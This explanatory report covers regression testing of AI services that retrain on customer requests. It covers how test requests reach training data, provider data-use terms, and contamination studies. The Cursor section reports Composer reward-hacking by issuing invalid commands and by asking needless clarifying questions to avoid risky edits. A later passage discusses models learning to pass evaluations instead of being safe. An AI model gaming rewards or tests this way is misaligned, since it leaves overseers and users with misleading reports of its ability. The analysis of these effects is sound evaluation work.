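# Regression testing of a cloud AI service that keeps retraining

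## A service that keeps changing and a suite that runs every night

Regression testing means rerunning the same checks on a piece of software to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. The fixed set of checks is called a regression suite. Many companies now run such suites against AI services that they rent over the internet and do not control. Some of those services learn from the requests customers send, and a test is also a request. If the provider trains on the tests, the service can get better at the tested cases without getting better at the customer's real work. It can also get worse at kinds of input that the suite leaves out, while the suite still passes every night.

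Regression testing comes from ordinary programming, where a repair in one place often breaks something in another. Programmers who fix a bug usually write a test that would have caught it and then keep the test, so test suites grow. The imbus glossary entry *regression testing* reproduces two standard definitions. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers, defines regression testing as a search for new or newly uncovered defects in unchanged areas of the software. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 defines it as testing that follows a modification to the item or to its operating environment. In both definitions, the test comes after a change.

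Automation made regression tests easy to repeat. In an example on a Simon Fraser University course page, ten code changes an hour, twelve hours a day, 300 days a year, lead to up to 180,000 runs of a single test case in five years. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, repeated testing gives teams confidence that the software still meets expectations as it evolves, and saves them from rechecking unchanged code by hand.

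None of those 180,000 runs alters the program's code, though a test may leave rows in a database or files on a disk for testers to clear away. Hardly anyone writes down that testing leaves ordinary software unchanged, because it is so obvious, but this lets testers repeat a case as often as they like and trace a changed result to a change that somebody made.

An invented example shows what happens when the assumption fails. A provider runs a shared service that reads customers' scanned invoices and returns the supplier, date, tax and total. Clerks at one customer, a wholesaler, have typed out the correct values for 400 old invoices. Every night a script sends all 400 to the service, compares the answers with the clerks' values and reports the share of invoices with every value correct. In a year, the script sends each invoice 365 times, making 146,000 test requests in total. The score rises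 from 92% (368 invoices) in January to 96% (384 invoices) by June. The wholesaler wants to know whether the service has also got better at reading this week's invoices.

A suite for an AI model needs some adjustment even if the model never learns from it. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tried regression testing on a family of OpenAI language models, using the task of classifying comments as toxic or non-toxic. They argue that one failed case means little, because updates routinely change individual answers (10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong in their study) and a model can answer the same prompt differently between runs. They propose tracking slices, or groups of similar cases, and raising an alarm only when a slice's score moves past a threshold. The wholesaler's slices might be handwritten invoices, credit notes and invoices in foreign currencies.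 Slicing helps with noise, but it doesn't correct for test requests that raise the score themselves.

### Four ways a hosted model changes

The ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) separates locked systems, whose behaviour stays fixed after deployment, from adaptive ones, which keep changing. According to the syllabus, an adaptive system "may change its behavior during the testing or as a result of ...". It places many chatbots in between, since they run as locked models but get periodic updates. This middle category is too broad for a customer with a nightly suite, who needs to know whether their own requests feed the update. It helps to distinguish four arrangements.

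With a pinned version, the provider promises to keep one model unchanged under a fixed name, often one that includes a date. The suite then works as it would for ordinary software. The wholesaler can send its 400 invoices every night for a year, and the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) will be the same at the end. The promise eventually expires. OpenAI's list of model names gives gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 a shutdown date of April 1, 2027, about sixteen and a half months after the date in the name. Providers also don't pin every model. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a dated snapshot of a GPT-5 chat model "whose behavior won't change out from under published results".

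In a silent replacement, the provider swaps the model behind a name without changing the name. Ma and colleagues report that by November 2023 OpenAI had updated gpt-3.5-turbo twice without developers being able to see it, and other researchers have measured such changes in live services. More recently, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on June 24 the company updated the model behind the name `chat-latest`. Developers who read the changelog could learn of that update, but a nightly script that calls the model by name keeps running and tests a different model from that night on. The score may jump in either direction, but if the provider trained the replacement on other data, the wholesaler's invoices did not cause the jump.

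Under periodic retraining, the provider stores requests, along with any corrections customers supply, and trains a new version on them every few weeks or months. The nightly test runs may therefore have affected the model, since a month's log could hold each of the suite's 400 invoices thirty times. Pinning a model version gives only partial protection, because the provider could keep that version unchanged and still train its successor on the requests the pinned model received.

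Near-continuous retraining updates a model's weights every few days or hours, or as requests come in. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains this way on its users' interactions. With retraining this frequent, Monday night's test can affect the model being tested on Tuesday night.

Both kinds of retraining are forms of continuous retraining, in which the provider repeatedly updates a deployed model's weights using data it gathers while the model serves users. The model can learn from test requests under these two arrangements, but not under pinning or silent replacement. Whether it does so in a given service depends on what the provider logs, what it filters out and what the contract allows.

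### An old problem for systems that learn

Engineers faced the problem of testing learning systems well before language models. In *Online Machine Learning Testing == Extreme Testing*, Icev (2008) asked readers of Google's testing blog how to test a live prediction system while programmers changed its code every hour. In an earlier post that year, he had described Google's system for predicting which ads people would click. It learned from clicks, queries, landing pages and purchases, and his team tested it around the clock.

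Icev spends most of the later post listing open questions. He asks whether testers should train a smaller model, or use less data, so that a test finishes in hours rather than days. He also asks whether they should worry about overfitting in the test environment (learning particular examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers), whether the test data should stay fixed or change often, and what should trigger a change. He offers no answers and asks readers for ideas. His question about overfitting concerns models that engineers train for testing, and he does not describe test requests leaking into the live system.

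The algorithm he chose as his example, stochastic gradient descent, does show how such a leak would work. The model multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products to get z, and converts z into a probability f(z) between 0 and 1. After an example whose correct answer is t, the algorithm in its usual form adjusts every weight:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + η (t − f(z)) xᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 that a certain figure on a test invoice is the total, and it is the total, so t = 1. If η = 0.1 and the squares of the input values add up to 4, one update raises z by 0.1 × 0.30 × 4 = 0.12, which lifts the probability to 0.72. Thirty consecutive updates on that invoice bring it to about 0.93. These numbers are made up, and a real service would train on many other invoices in the meantime, which could strengthen the effect or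 cancel it. The calculation also needs t, so the provider has to receive the correct answer, or some stand-in for it, along with the scan.

One reader of Google's blog replied that when the result of a test on live data changes, an engineer cannot easily tell whether the algorithm or the data changed. A fixed suite avoids this problem because its inputs never vary. Unfortunately, this also means that the same 400 invoices end up in the provider's log every night.

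The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a post from January 2026, gives the clearest recent statement of the problem. It describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps adjusting its weights as users accept or reject its suggestions. After six months, the test report no longer describes the model in use. Continuous testing may not solve this because, in the post's words, "evaluation becomes part of the training distribution", the material from which the model learns, and the model may learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. The reasoning seems sound, but the post reports no experiment and gives no idea of how large the effect would be.

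The same author thought continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and was still some way off. That limits how far near-continuous retraining applies to the big chatbots, but it matters less for a model built for one job, such as reading invoices. Google's advertising models were already learning from live traffic in 2008. The loop also does not need continual learning. The post says developers currently collect feedback, tune a new version on it, evaluate that version and release it. A nightly suite could get into the training data at every round of this periodic retraining.

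The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post also distinguishes changing a model's weights from looking up stored information, which matters for the wholesaler. A service might store a customer's correction and retrieve it the next night, answering correctly with the same weights. Deleting the stored entry undoes the correction, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a particular lesson from the weights.

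No published study appears to trace the whole loop in a deployed service, in which nightly test requests enter the training data, the new model scores higher on the tests, and it then does worse on inputs that the suite lacks. There is evidence for each step, but it comes from different systems, and some of it is much stronger than the rest. The case for the whole loop therefore has to combine separate findings, and one step may not lead to the next. For example, a provider might log every test request but remove duplicates before training, which could eliminate most of the effect of the repetition.

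### Three reasons for a rising score

The wholesaler's score rose from 368 correct invoices to 384. The most welcome explanation would be that the service really improved. For example, the provider may have found a better way to handle faded scans, so the service now reads everyone's invoices more accurately, including ones it has never received.

Training on the test cases would produce the same report. The service would have fitted itself to these 400 documents, and the gain might not carry over fully to others. Some of it may, since 400 real invoices with correct answers are decent training material, and a model that learns one supplier's layout from them should do better on that supplier's next invoice. But the wholesaler can no longer generalise from the score. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues require test data completely independent of the training data for any statistical claim about accuracy.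 If the 400 invoices were a random, independent sample in January, the 92% had a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. Once the service has trained on them, the wholesaler can't put a valid margin of error on June's 96%.

Choosing which version of a model to release can raise the score even if no test invoice enters the training data. A provider that frequently retrains accumulates checkpoints (saved versions of the model's weights) and has to decide which to release. The syllabus describes a simple rule for systems that learn by themselves: run automated tests after each change, keep the change if the system has improved, and otherwise go back to the previous state. If the tests include the wholesaler's invoices, or close copies of them, the provider will keep changes that happen to suit those invoices and discard others. This requires the provider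 to see the scores, so scores that the wholesaler keeps to itself cannot influence a release.

The nightly report alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. It would help to compare the score on the 400 test invoices with the score on similar invoices that the service has never received. Real improvement should raise both scores by about the same amount, while training on the tests or selection by test score would raise the score on the 400 more. In this report, drift toward the suite means a change in the service that raises its score on the test cases more than its performance on comparable cases it has never received. Drift and real improvement can also occur together. Of the sixteen newly correct invoices, ten might reflect better reading in general and six might reflect the testing.

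In machine learning, "drift" more often means a change in the world outside the model. The syllabus distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the correct answer for a given input. If suppliers move to a new invoice layout, that is data drift. A fixed suite cannot detect it because its 400 invoices keep the old layout, so the score stays at 96% while the wholesaler's staff correct more and more mistakes by hand.

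Data drift looks just like drift toward the suite, with a good report and bad results, but the remedies differ. Data drift calls for newer test cases and usually for retraining on recent invoices, whereas each round of retraining may worsen drift toward the suite if the tests are still in the log. Standard drift monitors will not necessarily distinguish the two. One common kind compares the statistical profile of recent inputs and outputs with an earlier one. It should detect a new layout, but it could easily miss a service that has become fitted to the suite's 400 documents while customers kept sending the same kinds of documents as before.

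Concept drift can make the nightly score fall when the service improves. Suppose tax law changes which amount on an invoice counts as taxable, and the wholesaler wants old documents read under the new rule too. A service that learns the rule from recent corrections will fail some of the 400 cases every night until the clerks update the expected answers.

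## How test requests become training data

An invoice from the wholesaler's test suite has to pass through several steps before it can change the model, and either the provider or the customer can stop it. Textract, a document-reading service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a useful real example because businesses pay to run their invoices through it and AWS publishes the terms on which it uses them. Those terms don't rule out training Textract on a customer's test suite, though nobody appears to have shown that AWS has done so.

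### Following one invoice

On Monday night the script sends the scan of one test case, invoice 217, to the service. The clerks' typed values stay on the wholesaler's own computer, where the script compares them with the service's answer. The wholesaler could keep invoice 217 out of training by never sending it, but then it couldn't use the invoice for testing.

After the service answers, the provider keeps some record of the request, though that record may contain very little. According to *Data Handling*, Oracle's page about its document-reading service, the service processes each image in memory and stores no customer data. Oracle logs only details such as the time and size of the request, so invoice 217 would not become training data there.

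According to the *Amazon Textract FAQs*, AWS may store the documents and images it receives and use them to improve Textract and its other AI products, including through "the development and training of related technologies". Customers can opt out or ask AWS to delete what it has stored. A short storage period does not necessarily keep test requests out of training. If a provider deletes every request after 30 days and retrains once a quarter, the log still holds thirty copies of invoice 217 when training starts.

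Next, the provider filters the log. OpenAI and Anthropic describe steps to reduce or obscure personal data, but a privacy filter might blank out a name on invoice 217 and leave the layout and the total. To remove tests, a provider would have to recognise them, and it has no list of the wholesaler's private cases. Exact duplicates are easier to catch, since the same file arrives every night, but a simple duplicate check would miss scans that a script had rotated or blurred to make the test harder.

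Training also needs a label for the scan, like the correct answer t in the gradient descent example. A customer's correction can supply it, or the provider's staff can type it in. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), for example, human reviewers may read and annotate what people send to the free version of its programming interface (API). A provider might also use the current model's answer as the label, and training could then reinforce a mistake on invoice 217.

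Few providers need every request, so they may train on a sample. Suppose a provider picks 1% of a month's requests at random. An invoice that a customer sent once has a 1% chance of selection. Invoice 217 went in thirty times, so its chance of selection at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

On average, about 104 of the suite's 400 invoices would end up in the training data. If the provider removed duplicates before sampling, the figure would be four. These rates are invented, but the gap shows how much can depend on routine data cleaning that customers never see.

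Last, the provider has to release the model it has trained. It may test the new checkpoint and discard it, and a customer on a pinned version won't receive it until they move to a newer one. *Amazon Textract announces accuracy and feature updates to DetectDocumentText and AnalyzeDocument APIs* (2025), AWS's notice of a June 2025 release, lists better reading of low-resolution documents and of similar characters such as 0 and O. AWS also says in the notice that it regularly improves the underlying models "based on customer feedback". That could mean support complaints as easily as stored scans, so the notice doesn't establish that customers' documents trained the new model.

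### What the suite gives away

The wholesaler's script sends only inputs, which is the mildest kind of leak but can still be useful to a provider. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues argue in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) that test prompts make better training material than ordinary web text because they include instructions for the task. They cite earlier work in which training on text with instructions improved a model's performance even without the correct answers.

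Some test suites also send the expected answers to the service. Testers often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show the model what they want, and if those examples come from the suite, the prompt includes their answers. Balloccu and colleagues found published evaluations that did this, and they regard leaked answers as the worst case.

Feedback can reveal an answer indirectly. A tester who corrects a wrong total in the provider's review screen gives the provider the right one. A provider could also treat a repeated request as a sign that the first answer was bad. GitHub says it may collect signals from users of Copilot, its coding assistant, such as which outputs they accepted or modified and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

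Leaks through automated grading are easier to overlook. A script can check an invoice total by comparing two numbers, but a written summary of payment terms can be correct in many different wordings, so testers often ask a language model to grade it. The grading prompt usually contains the original question, the service's answer and the expected answer. If the grader is the same service, the script sends the provider the whole test case, with the correct answer labeled. If 400 such cases run each night, grading adds 400 requests.

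Customers can keep grading requests out of the service's training data by running the grader on their own computer, or by using another provider's grader under a contract that rules out training on its inputs. Pinning the grader's version keeps the marking consistent but doesn't stop the provider from training on the requests sent to it.

A customer can also share its tests deliberately. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes settings that let organisations share evaluation data with the company, which uses it to measure model quality and to inform later evaluation and training. Sharing is off by default, and only an organisation's owner can turn it on. In return, OpenAI currently processes up to seven shared evaluation runs a week for free, enough for a test suite that runs once a night.

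OpenAI also gives some organisations free daily usage on ordinary requests that they agree to share with it. Larger customers get up to a million tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) a day on one group of models. If each invoice took 2,000 tokens, the wholesaler's 400 invoices would use 800,000, which is within the allowance. The eligible models include gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, the pinned version mentioned earlier, so a team that shares its test traffic to save money could help train that model's successor.

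### What researchers sent to ChatGPT in its first year

The largest count of test cases sent to a commercial AI service is now dated. Balloccu and colleagues searched for papers from late November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to early October 2023. They found 255 and judged 212 relevant, excluding those with little or no real evaluation of the models. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but not on API requests, so the team checked whether each paper's researchers had used the website or the API.

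In 90 of the 212 papers, about 42%, researchers used the website. They sent OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For more than half of the benchmarks, they sent over 95% of the material. Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the 90 teams had opted out of having their data used for training.

The total is a rough estimate. When a paper did not mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that its researchers had sent the whole dataset, which could make the total too high. Almost 94% of the samples came from datasets that the papers did not divide into training and test parts. Only about 5.6%, or roughly 264,000 samples, came from parts that the papers identified as test or development data. The survey also missed some requests, because it could not count unpublished experiments and left out API requests sent before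 March 2023, while OpenAI's policy still allowed training on them.

The survey measures exposure, which means that someone has sent a test case to the service at least once. Contamination goes further and means that the model's training data contains test material. OpenAI's policy said that it "may" train on these conversations, and outsiders could not see which ones it used. Balloccu and colleagues left experiments on the effect for later work, but pointed to one study in which ChatGPT improved on a benchmark it had already received.

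Use of the ChatGPT website in the surveyed papers fell quickly once OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API in March 2023, and a nightly suite today would normally run through an API. But Balloccu and colleagues suspected that researchers were still trying out prompts on the website before running the real experiment elsewhere, and papers rarely report that stage. Similarly, an employee who wants to know why invoice 217 failed could easily paste it into a personal ChatGPT account, along with the right answer, even if the company's suite never uses the website.

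### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, the code editor mentioned earlier, runs the request-to-training loop on purpose and has explained how it does so. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the version for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model toward behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward. In Jain's simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

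0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when p is below that. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. The company reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The same formula suggests that leaked tests could also lower a score. A test script might request suggestions and record them without ever accepting one. If Cursor counted those suggestions as rejected, each would receive a reward of −0.25, and training would push the model toward showing nothing on the cases in the suite. Jain doesn't report this happening, but the example shows that a leaked test's effect depends on the label or reward the provider attaches to it.

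In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that can read files, run commands and edit code for a user. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then checks the new checkpoint for significant regressions with its evaluation suites, including one called CursorBench, and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day.

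Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The company reports that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and that response delays fell by 10.3%, but it gives no sample sizes or margins of error. These figures are reasonable evidence that training on live requests can shift a deployed model toward the behavior that training rewards, though they do not concern test requests.

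Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, where a model finds a way to earn a better reward without doing the job better. In the first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures. Another system might use the same kind of filter to keep test cases out of training.

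The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the editing rate began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward.

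Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder when the rewards come from real users, who want their work done and react when it isn't. The argument seems plausible for people but is much weaker for a nightly test script, which sends the same requests the next night however bad the answers were.

A single customer's test suite would also be a tiny part of Cursor's data. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so 400 test requests a day would be about one in a million. The share could be far larger in a model trained for one customer. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If a company sent such a model 1,600 real requests a day and 400 test requests a night, a fifth of its training data could come from the suite.

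Jain calls Cursor's method unusual. He writes that most other language model providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few months.

### What the providers' terms allow

Whether a provider may train on a test request usually depends on the type of account that sent it. Several of the large language-model companies distinguish between personal and business accounts. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that the company may train on content from ChatGPT and its other services for individuals unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on content from its business products or its API.

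Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* also treats consumer and commercial plans differently. Since 2025, people on the Free, Pro and Max plans have had to choose whether Anthropic may train on their chats and coding sessions. If they agree, the company keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. The change did not affect commercial plans or the API. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on interactions from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. It excluded the Business and Enterprise plans.

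Paying for a plan is therefore not enough to keep tests out of the training data. A developer who runs a test suite through a paid personal account may be contributing training data, while a colleague who runs it through the company's business plan is not.

Under the 2024 terms for its Gemini API, Google uses content from unpaid use to improve its products, but not content from paid use. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the paid terms apply to everyone, including unpaid users. Under a later version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, API use counts as paid only when it goes through a project with an active billing account. If a tester uses a free key to save money, the tests could fall under different terms from the company's real traffic, even though both go to the same service.

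AWS fits neither pattern, because it may use Textract customers' documents to improve its services unless they opt out, even though these customers are often businesses and pay by the page. AWS's service terms apply the same rule to other services, including its speech transcription and translation products. This matters more to the wholesaler than the rules for chatbots, because the service it uses is much more like Textract.

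According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on a customer's data when Privacy Mode is on, but may train on prompts, code and actions in the editor when it is off. Customers who use their own key for another company's model still send their requests through Cursor's servers, so they need to check both companies' terms.

| Service | Requests that may enter training | Requests that stay out by default | The customer's control |
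|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for individuals | Business products and API | Individuals can opt out; API customers can opt in |
| Anthropic | Free, Pro and Max, if the user allows it | Commercial plans and API | Privacy settings |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+ | Business and Enterprise | Opt-out in settings |
| Google Gemini API | Unpaid use, outside the European exceptions | Paid use | An active billing account |
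| Cursor | Use with Privacy Mode off | Use with Privacy Mode on | Privacy Mode |
| AWS Textract | Customers' documents and images | None listed for ordinary requests | Opt-out policy for the organisation |
| Oracle Document Understanding | None | All | None needed |

Opt-outs also differ in what happens to earlier requests. Under AWS's *AI services opt-out policies*, a service deletes the copies it had stored for improvement when a customer opts out. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, keeps shared data for a year after a customer stops sharing and may continue to train on it during that time. Depending on the provider, the wholesaler could opt out in June and still have its spring test runs in the training data that autumn.

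Opt-outs also have exceptions. *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's consumer terms as allowing training on material a user has given feedback on, even after an opt-out. A tester on a personal plan who clicks the feedback button under each wrong answer would make the suite's hardest cases available for training.

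Zero data retention is a stronger arrangement, under which the provider agrees not to keep requests after answering them. An invoice that isn't stored can't be used in a later training run. OpenAI doesn't let customers with this arrangement turn on data sharing, so they can't opt in by accident. There can be exceptions for safety checks. For example, Cursor has zero-retention agreements with its model providers for customers in Privacy Mode, but a provider may still store a request that triggers its abuse detectors.

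### Other customers' tests

A customer who opts out of contributing data to a shared model still gets updates trained on other customers' data. If the wholesaler opts out, its nightly scans stay out of training, but the service still learns from everyone who hasn't opted out, and the wholesaler gets the same new checkpoint as they do.

Some of those customers run test suites too. A rival wholesaler that buys from the same suppliers may send similar invoices every night. Other companies may test with a public collection of sample invoices, and if the wholesaler borrowed some of its 400 cases from that collection, the service could be training on those cases anyway. The wholesaler can't see whether this is happening or opt out for other customers.

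Customers are most exposed to this loop when their provider trains on their requests and then serves them the resulting model. This can happen to Textract customers who haven't opted out and Cursor users with Privacy Mode off. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on API customers' requests, but the next model they move to may have been trained on data from personal ChatGPT accounts, including any test cases people pasted there. Customers who stay on a pinned version avoid these effects until that version expires.

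Customers can also turn their own tests into training data. Textract lets them train an adapter, a private add-on that helps it answer questions about their own kinds of documents. According to AWS's *Data Protection in Amazon Textract*, the company deletes the training documents when the adapter is finished and does not log them, so they shouldn't reach the shared model. But if the wholesaler trains its adapter on invoices from the regression suite, those invoices will no longer test the adapter on unseen documents, and no data-use policy can prevent that.

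## What training on repeated test cases does to a model

If the provider does train on invoice 217, perhaps many times, the service may read that invoice better, and it may also read some other document worse. But a model can memorise a test case without getting worse at anything else, or lose an older skill while its test score barely changes.

### How many copies it takes

In the most careful experiment on the gain, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which consists of 5,000 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (weights). The training data included 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the test set. The team trained a separate model for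 each combination of size and number of copies it tested, then gave each model the same 5,000 problems.

With up to about 10 copies of the test set in their training data, the models solved hardly more problems than models trained on none. Near 100 copies, the scores jumped to the ceiling. But the copies affected the models well before the scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, a number that falls as a model gives the correct text a higher probability. With a single copy, almost every model reached a lower loss on the solutions than the team estimated was possible with unlimited training on clean text. So a flat score in a test suite's first weeks doesn't prove that the tests are staying out of the training data.

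The models had memorized the solutions. In separate tests, the team changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers. No model got more than 0.04% of these versions right, or two problems in 5,000, even after training on 316 copies of the originals. Similarly, a service could learn to read invoice 217 perfectly without getting any better at reading the same supplier's next invoice.

That comparison goes too far in one respect, because models this small can barely do competition mathematics and could score highly only by memorising. The wholesaler's service already read 92% of the test invoices correctly in January, so it might learn something general from the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that their thresholds may shift in larger models.

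Answer length also matters, because a model must get every token right to recite a solution. If each token had a constant 99% chance of being right, a 15-token answer would be entirely correct 86% of the time and a 400-token answer about 2% of the time. In the experiment, scores generally fell with length, but the pattern was more complicated, and heavily contaminated models could recite long solutions. A supplier, a date, a tax amount and a total take up very few tokens, so they should be easy to memorise.

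### A hundred nights and a hundred copies

A nightly suite sends each case a hundred times in about three months, but the jump would come that soon only if the provider kept every run and trained on all of them. Removing exact duplicates would leave one copy of each case, and a 1% sample would leave one on average. Monthly retraining on only the latest month's log would use about thirty copies per round, although the model may retain some of what it learned in earlier rounds. Three passes over the same data would raise that count from thirty to ninety.

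Each copy in the experiment also came with its full solution, while the wholesaler's script sends only the scan. At the team's 20 training tokens per parameter, 100 copies of MATH make up about 2% of the training text for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. One customer's suite would rarely make up that much of the training text in a large shared service.

The threshold also depends on the task. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used multiple-choice and similar questions from seven benchmarks. They kept 10,000 questions out of training and inserted others between 4 and 144 times, at random places in the training text. These are the resulting accuracies:

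| Copies of each question | 124 million parameters | 774 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 49% | 52% |
| 4 | 48% | 65% | 68% |
| 12 | 57% | 81% | 82% |
| 32 | 81% | 93% | 92% |
| 144 | 96% | 96% | 95% |

On multiple-choice questions, four copies of the test questions in the training data are enough to raise the largest model's accuracy by about 16 points. This is probably because a small shift in probability can change which option the model picks, while a written solution requires many correct tokens in a row. Reading a total off an invoice falls somewhere in between, because the model has to write the answer, but the answer is short.

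### Leaks during later training

Both teams put the test cases into a model's initial training. A provider that retrains a deployed service does something closer to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Fewer copies may be enough with fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. However, more than a quarter of its training examples were test material, and on one of the six benchmarks it did no better than the clean model.

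Training on even part of a test set can raise a model's score on it. In *Chasing Shadows*, a study of mistakes in security research, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) leaked 20% of a test set into fine-tuning. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. It kept rising almost in a straight line as they leaked more. So if a provider's sampling picked up 104 of the wholesaler's 400 invoices, as in the earlier example, the suite's score could rise even though most of its cases never reached training.

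Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, chose 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly and trained it on 300 of them for ten passes. Afterwards, models often reproduced the answer options of those 300 questions closely enough for the team to distinguish them from the other 300. The experiment shows that training on a set about the size of the wholesaler's suite can leave a recognisable trace, though the team was testing ways to detect leaks and didn't set out to measure the gain in score.

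Training on reworded test items can also raise scores on unseen items from the same benchmark, which memorisation alone would not explain. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with reworded items from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles set in short stories. After five passes through the data, one of the models outscored a counterpart trained without the reworded items by 15.0 percentage points on the original versions of those items, and by 12.6 points on MuSR items it had not seen in any form. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat.

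So most of the gain carried over to new items from the same benchmark, but apparently not beyond it. Training on the wholesaler's 400 invoices might therefore improve results on both those invoices and its current work if the two are similar. But if the 400 are old invoices from suppliers it has since dropped, the gain could carry over to other invoices from those suppliers without helping the model read the ones that arrive this week.

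### When the model supplies its own answers

In the experiments so far, the training data contained correct answers. A provider without corrections might train on the service's own output instead, and the measured score can then rise without the service getting any better at reading.

*Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a loop of this kind with a model that estimates house prices. The model starts with 30% of the Boston housing dataset. Each simulated user receives an estimate and, with probability p, pays a price close to it. Otherwise the user pays the original price. The new price replaces the oldest one in the data, and the model retrains after a set number of sales (20 in the published charts).

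Khritankov held back a quarter of the current data each time to test the model. The model's R², the share of price variation it accounts for, rose toward a perfect 1.0 when most users followed its estimates closely. When fewer than half did, R² sometimes stalled or fell. It rose because prices moved toward the model's estimates, and the test could not reveal this because the held-back data contained the same altered prices.

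Something similar could happen at the wholesaler if busy staff approved the service's readings without checking them. The provider would log each approved reading as a correct answer, and the service's results on tests that used logged data would keep improving. The clerks typed the nightly suite's expected values from the invoices, so a service trained on its own mistakes would keep failing those cases, as long as the expected values never came from the service's own readings.

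### Released models that recite their tests

The controlled experiments use models trained for the purpose, whereas *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) audits four publicly released base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer when neither was in the prompt.

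Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions. In one case it reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. It did the same for 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models.

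The audit is strong evidence that complete test items can remain in the weights of released models. It is weaker evidence of how much those items inflate a score. Marking every leaked item wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them unaided, which is surely too harsh for a capable model, and there is no clean version of ERNIE to compare with. The audit also can't show that the items leaked through test requests, because the benchmarks are public and may reach training data through many websites.

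### How learning one case can spoil another

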